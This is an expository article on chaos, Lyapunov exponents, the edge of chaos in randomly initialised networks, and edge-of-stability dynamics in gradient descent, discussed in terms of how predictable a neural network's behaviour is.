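# Order, chaos and sensitivity in trained neural networks, and what they imply for predictable behaviour

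## Chaos, sensitivity and three kinds of predictability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. The network's sensitivity is how much its output changes in response to a small change elsewhere, such as in a word of the input, a rounding error in the arithmetic, or the random numbers from which training began. Some small changes die out before they reach the output, while others grow until the output is completely different. In *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues credit the mathematician Henri Poincaré with observing that long-range prediction works only where the law of motion does not amplify the initial uncertainty too quickly. In dynamical systems theory, the study of such laws, a system is ordered if nearby states draw together and chaotic if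 they separate exponentially fast.

The subject matters in practice because people judge networks from samples. A company tests a model on a few thousand inputs to predict what it will do on the rest. An auditor changes one detail of an input, such as the name on a job application, to learn whether the name caused the new answer or whether any small change might have done so. Whether chaos would make these tests pointless depends on the kind of prediction the tester wants, which is easiest to see in a system far simpler than a network.

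### Networks and language models

The plainest kind of network consists of layers of units, each unit holding one number. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products for each new unit, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. If x is the list of numbers in one layer, W the table of weights and b the list of thresholds, the next layer is

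x′ = g(Wx − b),

where g is the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, and tanh, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Without g, a stack of layers would amount to a single multiplication by one matrix, and a given small change of input would have the same effect everywhere. The bends in g are the reason a network can be sensitive at one input and indifferent at another.

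Training starts from random weights. A loss function L measures how wrong the outputs are on example data, and gradient descent moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w′ = w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of the examples.

A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by making the probability of a token with logit z proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. If the highest logit is 2 points above the second highest, the top token is about 7 times as probable as the runner-up at T = 1 and about 55 times as probable at T = 0.5. In the limit T → 0, the program always chooses the token with the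 highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In theory, greedy decoding makes the whole output a fixed function of the prompt.

### Iterated maps and the Lyapunov exponent

An iterated map is a rule F applied repeatedly to a state: xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). The state is the list of numbers the rule acts on, and the sequence of states is a trajectory. Most trajectories eventually settle onto an attractor, which *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) defines as the set of values that the solution takes in the long run. An attractor can be a single resting point or a repeating cycle, but in a chaotic system it is usually a more intricate set, over which the trajectory moves without ever repeating.

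Now take two copies of the system whose states differ by a small amount δ. After one step they differ by F(x + δ) − F(x), which for small δ is very nearly J(x)δ. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. A matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and its largest singular value is the greatest stretching factor it applies to any direction. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of n steps is the product of the n one-step Jacobians along the trajectory. Writing σ for the largest singular value of that product, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

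λₙ(x₀) = (1/n) ln σ.

The quantity λₙ is the average exponential growth rate of small differences over n steps from the starting point x₀. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the limit of λₙ as n goes to infinity. A theorem of Oseledets gives conditions under which this limit exists and is the same for almost every starting point. Small differences vanish if λ is negative, and the system is chaotic if λ is positive and the motion stays bounded.

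Measuring λ takes little more than two simulations. Magri and colleagues let a run settle onto its attractor, displace a copy by a tiny amount (typically 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³) and plot the logarithm of the distance between the two against time. The slope of the straight part of the plot gives λ. The straight part ends because two states on a bounded attractor can only get so far apart. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, Magri and colleagues got 0.929 per unit of time by averaging over ten such pairs, and 0.905 from an algorithm that computes all three of the system's exponents.

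The prediction horizon follows in two lines. An initial error δ grows to about δ·exp(λt) after time t. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has to stop when δ·exp(λt) = Δ, and taking logarithms gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The horizon grows with the logarithm of the initial precision, so measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds only 6.9/λ to the horizon, however long it was before.

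Boffetta and colleagues derive this formula but call it "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems, for two reasons. First, the exponent is an average, and the actual stretching fluctuates around it along a trajectory. Second, the exponent describes infinitesimal errors, while real errors are finite. *Predictability in the large* addresses the second problem with an exponent λ(δ) that depends on the error size δ, and reports that λ(δ) falls off as δ⁻² in fully developed turbulence. Large errors there grow far more slowly than small ones, so a coarse forecast can remain useful beyond the horizon that the simple formula predicts. The same caution applies to networks, where a rounding error and a changed word are perturbations of very different sizes.

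### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ), began as a toy model of animal populations. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is a fixed parameter. At r = 4 the map is chaotic and, unusually for a chaotic map, exactly solvable.

The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) has slope 4(1 − 2x), so one step multiplies a small error by as much as 4 near the ends of the interval and by almost 0 near the middle. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value along a typical orbit. Anteneodo's *Statistics of finite-time Lyapunov exponents in the Ulam map* uses the substitution x = sin²(πz/2), which turns the map into a tent map with slope ±2 everywhere, so λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. An error of one millionth therefore grows to order one after ln(10⁶)/ln 2 ≈ 20 steps.

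The closely related doubling map also shows where the 20 comes from. It takes x to 2x and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. Boffetta and colleagues point out that k correct digits after t steps require t + k correct digits at the start. An x known to one part in a million has about 20 known binary digits, and each step loses one, so none are left after about 20 steps.

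The logistic map's long-run statistics remain predictable even when its trajectory does not. For almost every start, the fraction of time that the map spends near x follows the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))) over a long run. The state is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 per cent of the time. Thiffeault, in *Example program for invariant distribution and Lyapunov exponent of logistic map*, shows both the sensitivity and the density with one short script. The gap between two trajectories that start 10⁻¹⁰ apart grows roughly as 2ⁿ over n steps, until it is as large as the interval allows. In the same script, 20,000 random starting points, spread evenly at first, settle into the predicted density within 50 steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 53 binary digits, so by step 50 the computed trajectories have almost nothing to do with the exact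 ones from the same starting points, but their histogram still matches the predicted density.

### Three kinds of predictability

Single-run predictability means being able to predict, or at least reproduce, the exact output of one run. Chaos makes this impossible beyond the prediction horizon. With perfect arithmetic and a perfectly known starting value, the logistic map's future could be computed exactly, but any error, however small, limits how far ahead it can be predicted.

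Statistical predictability means that someone can predict how often each outcome occurs over many inputs and runs. In the logistic map at r = 4, it is as good as it could be. Chaos can even help, by making a trajectory's long-run averages independent of where it started. *Applications of large deviation theory in geophysical fluid dynamics and climate science* (2021) states that, in a well-behaved class of chaotic systems, long time averages from almost any start near the attractor equal the average over the attractor. It concludes that chaos makes it possible to define a climate. In an example closer to computing, Magri and colleagues say that running the same fluid simulation on a different number of processors should soon produce a completely different flow at any given instant, but with the same statistics.

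For this, Magri and colleagues assume that every starting point leads to the same attractor. If there are several attractors, the frequencies depend on the share of runs that start in each one's basin of attraction, so a forecaster has to know that too. The rule must also stay the same, because nobody can work out what happens at r = 3.9 from the statistics at r = 4.

Worst-case predictability means that someone can give a bound that holds for every input in a stated set. For the logistic map at r = 4, the slope never exceeds 4 in size, so two trajectories that start δ apart are at most 4ⁿδ apart after n steps. If δ is 0.000001, the bound stops being informative after 10 steps, half the typical horizon. The bound is not too pessimistic, because a trajectory that starts at exactly 0 stays there, while one that starts at 0.000001 reaches 0.73 by the tenth step.

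Almost no randomly chosen starting point behaves like that. Anteneodo calculated exactly how much the finite-time exponent varies, and the exponent's standard deviation over n steps is close to 1.28/n. Over 20 steps that is 0.064 around a mean of 0.693, enough to move the horizon by about two steps in either direction. A sample of a few hundred starting points would correctly give a horizon of about 20 steps, but would probably miss the region near 0 where it is 10.

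A bad worst case can also occur without chaos. At r = 3.2 the logistic map is ordered. Almost every trajectory settles into a cycle of two values, and near that cycle a small error shrinks to 40 per cent of its size per step on average. But the steepest slope is 3.2, and trajectories that start at 0 and 0.000001 are far apart after about 12 steps. Whether a system is chaotic depends on the average stretching, while a worst-case bound depends on the greatest stretching anywhere in the stated set. Some worst-case bounds hold even in chaotic systems. For example, at r = 4 the state never leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

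Meteorologists drew part of this distinction long ago. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates "predictability of the first kind" with a forecast of the Lorenz system from imperfect measurements of its state, which is the single-run problem. Lorenz (1975) described predictions of the second kind as those not directly concerned with the order in which atmospheric states occur, such as predicting how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would affect the climate. Neither kind covers worst-case bounds, which matter more for neural networks than for weather because a person can search for the input on which a network does worst.

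### Where a neural network iterates

A language model repeats a step in each of three processes, which *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) calls the model's three clocks. The step is a layer in a forward pass, an update of the weights in training, and the choice of a token, which then joins the input, in generation. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers kept for every token, and attention, a weighted averaging over the text so far, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The three processes are nested, since every new token takes at least one run through all the layers, and training fixes the weights that the other two processes use. A small difference can enter any of them, such as a rounding error between layers, a different order of training examples or one changed token.

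How much of the theory applies depends on the case. Depth is the cleanest case mathematically, because a forward pass is a chain of differentiable or nearly differentiable maps whose Jacobian can be computed. But transformers have a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 according to Farid, so there is no long-run limit and only the finite-time exponent makes sense. Its sign alone is then not very informative, because the total growth also depends on the number of layers. An exponent of 0.1 per layer multiplies a small difference by 3.3 over 12 layers and by about 22,000 over 100.

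*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) lists further differences between a deep network and an ordinary dynamical system. The weights differ from layer to layer, so the network applies a series of different maps instead of repeating one. The number of units can also differ between layers, in which case the dimension of the state changes. The weights are also a product of training, which limits how far the largest singular value can grow. The theory of random networks, with its ordered and chaotic phases and the edge of chaos between them, describes the weights before training.

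Training has no fixed map either, because the random batches act as noise and engineers usually change the learning rate on a schedule.

Generated text is the furthest from the textbook case. Its state is the entire context, which gets longer with every token, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Farid notes that claims about loops or attractors in generated text therefore describe only the recent tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so under greedy decoding a small shift in the logits either leaves the chosen token unchanged or replaces it with another, which is called a token flip. An error in the logits may therefore have no effect on the text for hundreds of tokens and then change a whole word at once. This is a poor match for the smooth exponential growth that the horizon formula assumes.

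## How differences grow or shrink in untrained networks

Training starts from random weights, so every network is at first a random function. An engineer chooses only how widely the weights are spread. In a plain stack of layers, that spread determines whether a small difference between two inputs tends to grow or shrink as it passes through. In a wide network the randomness largely averages out, so a short calculation can predict the growth or shrinkage.

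### Chaos in a random recurrent network

The calculation began with recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back to one another. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied a network of N units. Without input, the state xᵢ of each unit decays towards zero. Each unit's input is the sum of Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) over all units j. The weights Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N, so the coupling strength g is the only setting. In a very large network, activity dies out if g is below 1, but continues indefinitely and is chaotic if g is above 1.

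The threshold is 1 because tanh(x) is nearly equal to x when x is small, so only the matrix J and the decay determine whether a slight disturbance of the silent network grows or shrinks. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) explains that the eigenvalues of J fill a disk of radius g when N is large, and that the decay can cancel growth only up to a rate of 1. When g exceeds 1, some disturbances therefore grow faster than the decay can cancel.

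Chaos is weak just above the threshold. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) gives the largest Lyapunov exponent there as about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1 that is 0.005 per unit of time, where one unit is the time an isolated neuron's activity takes to decay by a factor of e. The distance between two nearby states therefore takes 200 units of time to grow by the same factor.

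In *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (2018), Crisanti and Sompolinsky returned to the model and pointed out that a finite network's exponent is random, because it depends on the randomly drawn weights. It settles on a fixed value only as N goes to infinity. Clark, working with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved a problem that the 1988 paper had left open and derived all N exponents of a large network, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ. The number of directions in which differences grow is proportional to N.

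Engelken and colleagues note in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) that a recurrent network unrolled in time is an infinitely deep layered network with the same weights in every layer, unlike an ordinary layered network.

### The variance map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, carried the theory over to layered networks. Write hⱼ for the number that unit j receives before it applies the activation function, which from here on is φ. The next layer receives

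h′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ) + bᵢ.

The weights Wᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer (its width). The biases b are the thresholds of the previous section with the sign reversed, and they have variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the sum the same size at any width.

Suppose first that the values hⱼ in one layer are fixed. Each h′ᵢ is then a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

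σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ)² + σ_b².

In a wide layer, the average over units is close to its expected value. If the hⱼ are Gaussian with variance q, the variance in the next layer is therefore

q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian number and E stands for the average over z. This is the variance map. It reduces a layer with thousands of units to an iterated map of one number, and physicists call this kind of reduction mean-field theory. For tanh the map is well behaved. Whatever the size of the input, q moves to a fixed point q*, often within only 4 layers in the simulations of Poole and colleagues. After that, all inputs produce signals of the same typical size, and only their directions can tell them apart.

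### The growth factor χ₁

Now send two inputs through the same network, and let δⱼ be the difference between their values at unit j. The biases are the same for both inputs and cancel, so the difference in the next layer is

δ′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ [φ(hⱼ) − φ(hⱼ − δⱼ)].

For small δⱼ the bracket is very nearly φ′(hⱼ)δⱼ, the slope of the activation function times the difference. Let d² be the squared distance between the two inputs, averaged over the units. By the same argument as before, the next squared distance is σ_w² times the average of φ′(hⱼ)²δⱼ². In a wide random network, the slope at a unit is unrelated to the difference there, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The new squared distance is χ₁d², with

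χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

Larger weights amplify differences, but they also raise q*, which pushes more units into the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero and differences shrink. Evaluating the two formulas numerically for tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 gives the following values.

| Weight variance σ_w² | q* | χ₁ | Squared distance after 50 layers | Distance after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
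| 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.9 | × 0.005 | × 0.07 |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2.29 | 0.92 | 1.1 | × 117 | × 11 |

The last two columns differ because χ₁ multiplies the squared distance. The distance itself grows by a factor of √χ₁ per layer, so the Lyapunov exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁, about 0.048 for χ₁ = 1.1 and −0.053 for χ₁ = 0.9. The literature is imprecise about this distinction, and missing it can make the exponent wrong by a factor of two. Poole and colleagues call χ₁ a stretch factor and say only that its logarithm is "related to" the Lyapunov exponent. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, introduces χ₁ as the factor by which a small distance grows, although the equations apply it to the squared distance. Clark's formula for the recurrent network without decay, ln(g√E[φ′²]), includes the square root, so it equals ½ ln χ₁ when σ_w = g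 and there are no biases.

### Two phases and the depth scale between them

Nearby inputs converge with depth if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The line χ₁ = 1 in the plane of weight variance and bias variance is called the edge of chaos. For tanh networks without biases, the edge is at σ_w² = 1. Larger biases move it to larger σ_w², because a bias shifts both inputs the same way and makes them more alike.

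Differences cannot keep growing forever in the chaotic phase, because all signals have the same size q*. Poole and colleagues track the correlation c between two inputs, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Once the sizes have settled, c equals 1 − d²/(2q*). In the ordered phase, every pair ends at c = 1. In the chaotic phase, every pair moves towards the same lower value c*, which falls towards 0 as the weights grow. Two photographs of the same dog would end up as far apart as a photograph of a dog and one of a car. Both phases therefore destroy the information about which inputs were similar. Correlations typically need about 20 layers to approach their final value. Poole and colleagues call the process transient chaos, since a real network may well end before the process does.

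Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers the information survives in *Deep Information Propagation*. Once the correlation is close to its final value, the remaining difference shrinks as exp(−l/ξ) over l layers, where ξ is the depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 layers for χ₁ = 0.99. As χ₁ approaches 1 from either side, ξ goes to infinity.

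At the edge itself, differences no longer decay exponentially. Small ones are nearly preserved, but large ones still shrink. For smooth activation functions, Caesar gives the rule that a starting difference of ε = 1 − c becomes ε/(1 + κεl) after l layers, where κ measures how curved the activation function is over the range of the signals. At the setting Caesar recommends for 96 layers, κ is about 0.02. Two unrelated inputs (ε = 1) would then end at ε = 0.33, while a pair that starts at ε = 0.001 would hardly change.

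### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Engineers care about the two phases because they affect training. Gradient descent uses the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A small change to a weight in an early layer reaches the loss only through all the later layers, so it grows or shrinks like any other small difference. Programs compute the gradient backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and Schoenholz and colleagues showed that each step back multiplies the average squared gradient by the same χ₁. Their derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. This is an approximation, but the result matched their measurements in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each.

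Over 240 layers, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹¹ if χ₁ = 0.9 and grows by a factor of nearly 10¹⁰ if χ₁ = 1.1. When it shrinks this much, the early layers barely learn (the vanishing gradient problem). When it grows this much, a single update can change the weights far too much (the exploding gradient problem). Either way, no single learning rate suits both the early and late layers.

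Schoenholz and colleagues then trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers, with initial weight variances from 1 to 4, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ. This limit held for both data sets, two training algorithms and different lengths of training. The researchers could not explain why the factor is 6.

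Dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, removes the edge. If the same input passes through the network twice with different units switched off, the two copies no longer coincide, so c = 1 is no longer a resting point. In the experiments of Schoenholz and colleagues, switching off 1 per cent of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, calculated that the depth scale at the former edge falls as h^(−1/2) for smooth activation functions such as tanh and as h^(−1/3) for those with a kink, where h is the size of the disturbance that dropout adds per layer.

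### The single critical point of ReLU

The framework of Schoenholz and colleagues leaves out ReLU, the most familiar kinked function, because its variance map may have no fixed point. ReLU is nevertheless easy to work out by hand. It removes the negative half of a Gaussian signal, so E[φ(√q z)²] = q/2. The slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′²] = 1/2 whatever q is. That gives

q′ = (σ_w²/2)q + σ_b² and χ₁ = σ_w²/2.

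The growth factor is 1 only at σ_w² = 2. There the variance map becomes q′ = q + σ_b², as Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*. The signal size q therefore grows by σ_b² in every layer and never settles, unless there are no biases, in which case every value of q is a fixed point. So the critical set is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0, whereas tanh has a critical line in the plane of the two variances. Engineers had already arrived at σ_w² = 2 with He initialization, a rule designed to keep the size of the signal constant.

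A ReLU network without biases is chaotic only in a weak sense when σ_w² > 2. Each layer multiplies both the squared distance between two nearby signals and their squared lengths by σ_w²/2, so a small difference grows in absolute terms but not relative to the signals.

A network at the edge of chaos may still fail to train. Price and colleagues studied a ReLU shifted to the right, which sets more units to zero and so could save computation. At its critical setting, the variance map has a fixed point that is stable only from below. Random fluctuations in layers of finite width soon push the variance above this point, and it then grows exponentially. Capping each unit's output solved the problem, and networks with up to 85 per cent of their units at zero then kept nearly full accuracy.

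### Average stretching and greatest stretching

The growth factor χ₁ describes how a small displacement in a random direction grows. Over L layers, χ₁ᴸ is the average of the squared singular values of the network's Jacobian. The greatest local stretching is the largest singular value, and its square can be far larger than this average. For example, if a matrix doubles squared length along half of its singular directions and reduces it to zero along the other half, the average is 1 but the largest squared singular value is 2.

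In their review *Neural networks* (2023), Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues report that the largest singular value can grow linearly with depth even at the edge of chaos. It can be calculated exactly for purely linear layers with Gaussian weights. At infinite width, the largest squared singular value after L critical layers is (L + 1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ, which is 4 after one layer and about 137 after 50, while the average stays at 1. Over 50 layers at the edge of chaos, the worst direction is therefore stretched about as much as an average direction is at χ₁ = 1.1. Because χ₁ measures only average stretching, it is the wrong measure of worst-case predictability, even in a random network.

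Pennington and colleagues proposed a stricter condition called dynamical isometry, which requires all singular values to be close to 1. Deep networks with independent Gaussian weights cannot meet it. Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without changing its length, can meet it when combined with tanh-shaped functions, but not with ReLU, which flattens some directions completely. Gabrié and colleagues report that isometry speeds up training, and that Xiao and colleagues used it in 2018 to train image networks of 10,000 layers without any of the usual training aids.

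### Residual connections, normalization and transformers

Most large networks use residual connections and normalization, which both change how differences between inputs grow or shrink from layer to layer. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that x′ = x + F(x), where F is the function the layer computes. Normalization rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size.

With residual connections alone, small differences can no longer die out, but they still grow exponentially. If F has independent random weights with mean zero, its contribution is on average unrelated to x, so the squared distances add. A block whose F would multiply a small squared distance by χ therefore multiplies it by 1 + χ in total. *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) shows the same growth in a toy network of one unit per layer, whose output is (1 + w)ᴸ times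 its input. With w near 1, each layer roughly doubles any difference. In the paper's test on 32-layer ReLU networks, adding residual connections without normalization even slowed training.

Adding normalization makes the transition more gradual, as a rough calculation indicates. Suppose that F receives a normalized copy of x and would multiply a small squared difference by 1.1. Suppose also that the squared length of x per unit starts at 1 and each block adds 1, so that it is l + 1 after l blocks. Normalization divides the squared difference by l + 1 before it enters F, so the next block multiplies the squared difference in x by only 1 + 1.1/(l + 1), a factor that approaches 1 with depth. After 50 blocks the squared difference has grown by a factor of about 1.4 relative to the squared length of the signal, compared with 117 in the plain network with χ₁ = 1.1. The growth follows a power of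 the depth instead of an exponential.

The order of the operations affects how fast differences grow. In the original transformer, normalization comes after the addition and resets the squared length to 1 in every block. With the same numbers, each block then multiplies the relative squared difference by 2.1/2 = 1.05, so it again grows exponentially, by a factor of about 11 over 50 blocks.

These estimates leave out attention, which mixes the signals of different tokens, and much less is known about complete transformers at initialization. Bachlechner and colleagues computed the Jacobian of randomly initialized transformers with the original layout. In shallow ones, the singular values clustered around 1. In deep ones, many were zero to machine precision, so many small changes to the input had no measurable effect on the output. This resembles the ordered phase, although the vanishing singular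 values don't determine how large the largest ones are. Clark cites Cowsik and colleagues (2025) as finding that closeness to the transition also predicts how well transformers train. The mean-field picture seems to carry over only in part, since when Fernandez Sarmiento used it to decide which layers should get the most dropout, the gains were most consistent in plain fully connected networks and smaller in transformers.

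Bachlechner and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying every F by a number that starts at zero and changes during training. Before training, each block therefore copies its input exactly, and all singular values equal 1. With this change, they trained plain networks with 10,000 layers and transformers with 120 layers.

### Finite width: the typical network and the average network

The formula for χ₁ is exact only at infinite width. In a layer of N units, the averages differ from their expected values by a relative amount of order 1/√N, and the amount varies from layer to layer. Caesar therefore treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk with one step per layer. The average step is ln χ₁ + a₁/N, and the variance grows by b₁/N per layer. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68.

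The correction a₁ is negative because fluctuations lower the average of a logarithm. In Caesar's example, each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays at 1 because a few networks draw many more 1.1s than 0.9s and end with large distances. But a 1.1 and a 0.9 multiply to 0.99, so in most networks the squared distance slowly shrinks, typically to about 0.6 after 100 layers.

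A typical network therefore needs slightly larger weights to stay at the edge. For tanh at this bias variance, the edge moves up by about 7.9/N in σ_w². At width 64 this formula gives a shift of 0.12, compared with 0.14 in simulations. The two differ because the formula is only the first term of a series. The critical point for the mean over networks moves the other way. Earlier calculations had found no shift at order 1/N, while simulations had found one. They disagreed because the calculations were about the mean over many networks and the simulations followed single networks.

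Gradients follow the same random walk. Caesar tracked the squared gradient backwards from the output through 96 layers of tanh networks of width 64. In the median network, it falls to 0.08 of its initial value at the infinite-width edge, but only to 0.83 at the corrected edge. Individual networks still vary widely around these medians. Caesar's figures imply that b₁ is about 4, which gives the logarithm of the squared gradient a standard deviation of about 2.4 after 96 layers, so a value ten times larger or smaller than the median would not be unusual. The theory predicts the distribution over random networks well, but the value in any one network remains uncertain.

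Caesar also tested whether the correction helps in practice by training a hundred tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for each initialization rule. The networks had no normalization or residual connections, and each trained for two passes through the data. Caesar's own rule, Crinit, places the network on the corrected edge.

| Initialization rule | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
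| LeCun (σ_w² = 1) | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| He (σ_w² = 2) | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |

The choice makes little difference at 32 layers but a large one at 96. Nearly all of the gain comes from choosing a good point on the edge and scaling the first layer to match, since the last two rows differ by less than the statistical error. The finite-width shift therefore matters more for understanding random networks than for training them. He initialization, which is right for ReLU, does worst here because it lies off the edge for tanh at these small biases.

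### From random weights to trained ones

The edge of chaos is a condition on the starting weights and is different from the edge of stability, which concerns the learning rate. All the experiments above test whether a network can be trained, which depends on its depth as well as its phase. By the rule of Schoenholz and colleagues, a 20-layer network can be trained on either side of the edge as long as ξ is more than about 3 layers, so a network that starts in the chaotic phase can still become a working model.

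The starting phase also does not determine how sensitive the trained model will be. The derivation of χ₁ assumed that the weights are independent of the signals passing through them, so the slope at a unit was unrelated to the difference arriving there. Training breaks this assumption because it changes the weights in response to those signals. It can make a network amplify the differences that matter for its task and shrink others, and an average over random directions would miss both effects. Measuring how a trained model responds to a changed word therefore requires the trained weights.

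## How training turns small differences into different models

A training run repeats the update w′ = w − η∇L(w) thousands or millions of times, so it is an iterated map whose state is the network's weights. Two runs that start with almost the same weights may therefore drift apart, like two trajectories of the logistic map. This depends on the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

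### Gradient descent as an iterated map

Take a single weight and a loss shaped like a parabola, L(w) = ½λ(w − w*)². The minimum is at w*, and λ is now the curvature, not a Lyapunov exponent. The slope at w is λ(w − w*), so one update gives

w′ − w* = (1 − ηλ)(w − w*).

With learning rate η and curvature λ, each update multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots the minimum each time but lands closer than before. If ηλ is above 2, the weight lands farther away at each step, so the run diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η.

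With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The eigenvectors of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the principal directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1. At a learning rate of η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 along the steep direction and 0.91 along the shallow one, so gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error along the steep direction grows in size by 20 per cent per step.

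The same multipliers apply to the gap between two runs. If runs with weights w and w + δ take a step on the same data, a small gap δ becomes (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. So I − ηH is the Jacobian of one training step. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, point out that a step can push two runs apart if the curvature exceeds 2/η or is negative, as on a ridge, where two nearby runs can slide down opposite sides. At η = 0.1 and curvature λ = −0.5, the gap grows by 5 per cent per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps.

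### The edge of stability

The curvature of a network's loss varies from point to point, unlike that of a parabola. Cohen and colleagues tracked the largest curvature, which they call the sharpness, while training networks on full batches, meaning that every update used all the training examples. The sharpness tended to rise during training, which they could not explain. In one image network, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228.

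At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η long before that. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network at η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness had passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a parabola, the run would have diverged. Instead, the loss began falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

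The oscillation itself holds the sharpness down. Suppose the weights are in a valley whose floor runs in direction u, at a displacement q up one of its walls, so that L = ½λ(u)q². The slope of the loss along the floor is then ½λ′(u)q², and gradient descent moves the weights towards the part of the valley where λ is smaller. The wider the oscillation, the stronger this push. Farid gives a two-variable model of the feedback by Damian and colleagues (2022):

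q′ = (1 − ηλ)q and λ′ = λ + η(α − cq²),

where α is the rate at which the sharpness would rise by itself and c is a positive constant. When λ is above 2/η, q grows until cq² is larger than α. The sharpness then falls below the threshold, the oscillation dies down, and the sharpness starts to rise again. Cohen and colleagues saw the same effect when they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately began to climb and stopped only at the edge of stability for the new rate.

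*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a simple function built to show this behaviour, training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. In ordinary training with small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at any particular value, although the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η.

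At the edge of stability, the multiplier along the sharpest direction is close to −1. A gap in that direction changes sign at every step but stays roughly the same size, so the edge of stability does not imply chaos. Farid tested this on a single-block transformer trained on full batches, using 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 and three seeds, which determined the random starting weights and data. For each seed, 48 of the learning rates worked, and over these 144 runs the final ηλ/2 had a median of 1.07 and a range of 1.00 to 1.21. In 26 of the runs, Farid also calculated how fast the gap to a nearby run would grow in the worst direction. The factor was between 0.9998 and 1.019 per two steps, which is neutral or weakly chaotic. Even at 1.019, a gap takes about 245 steps to grow tenfold.

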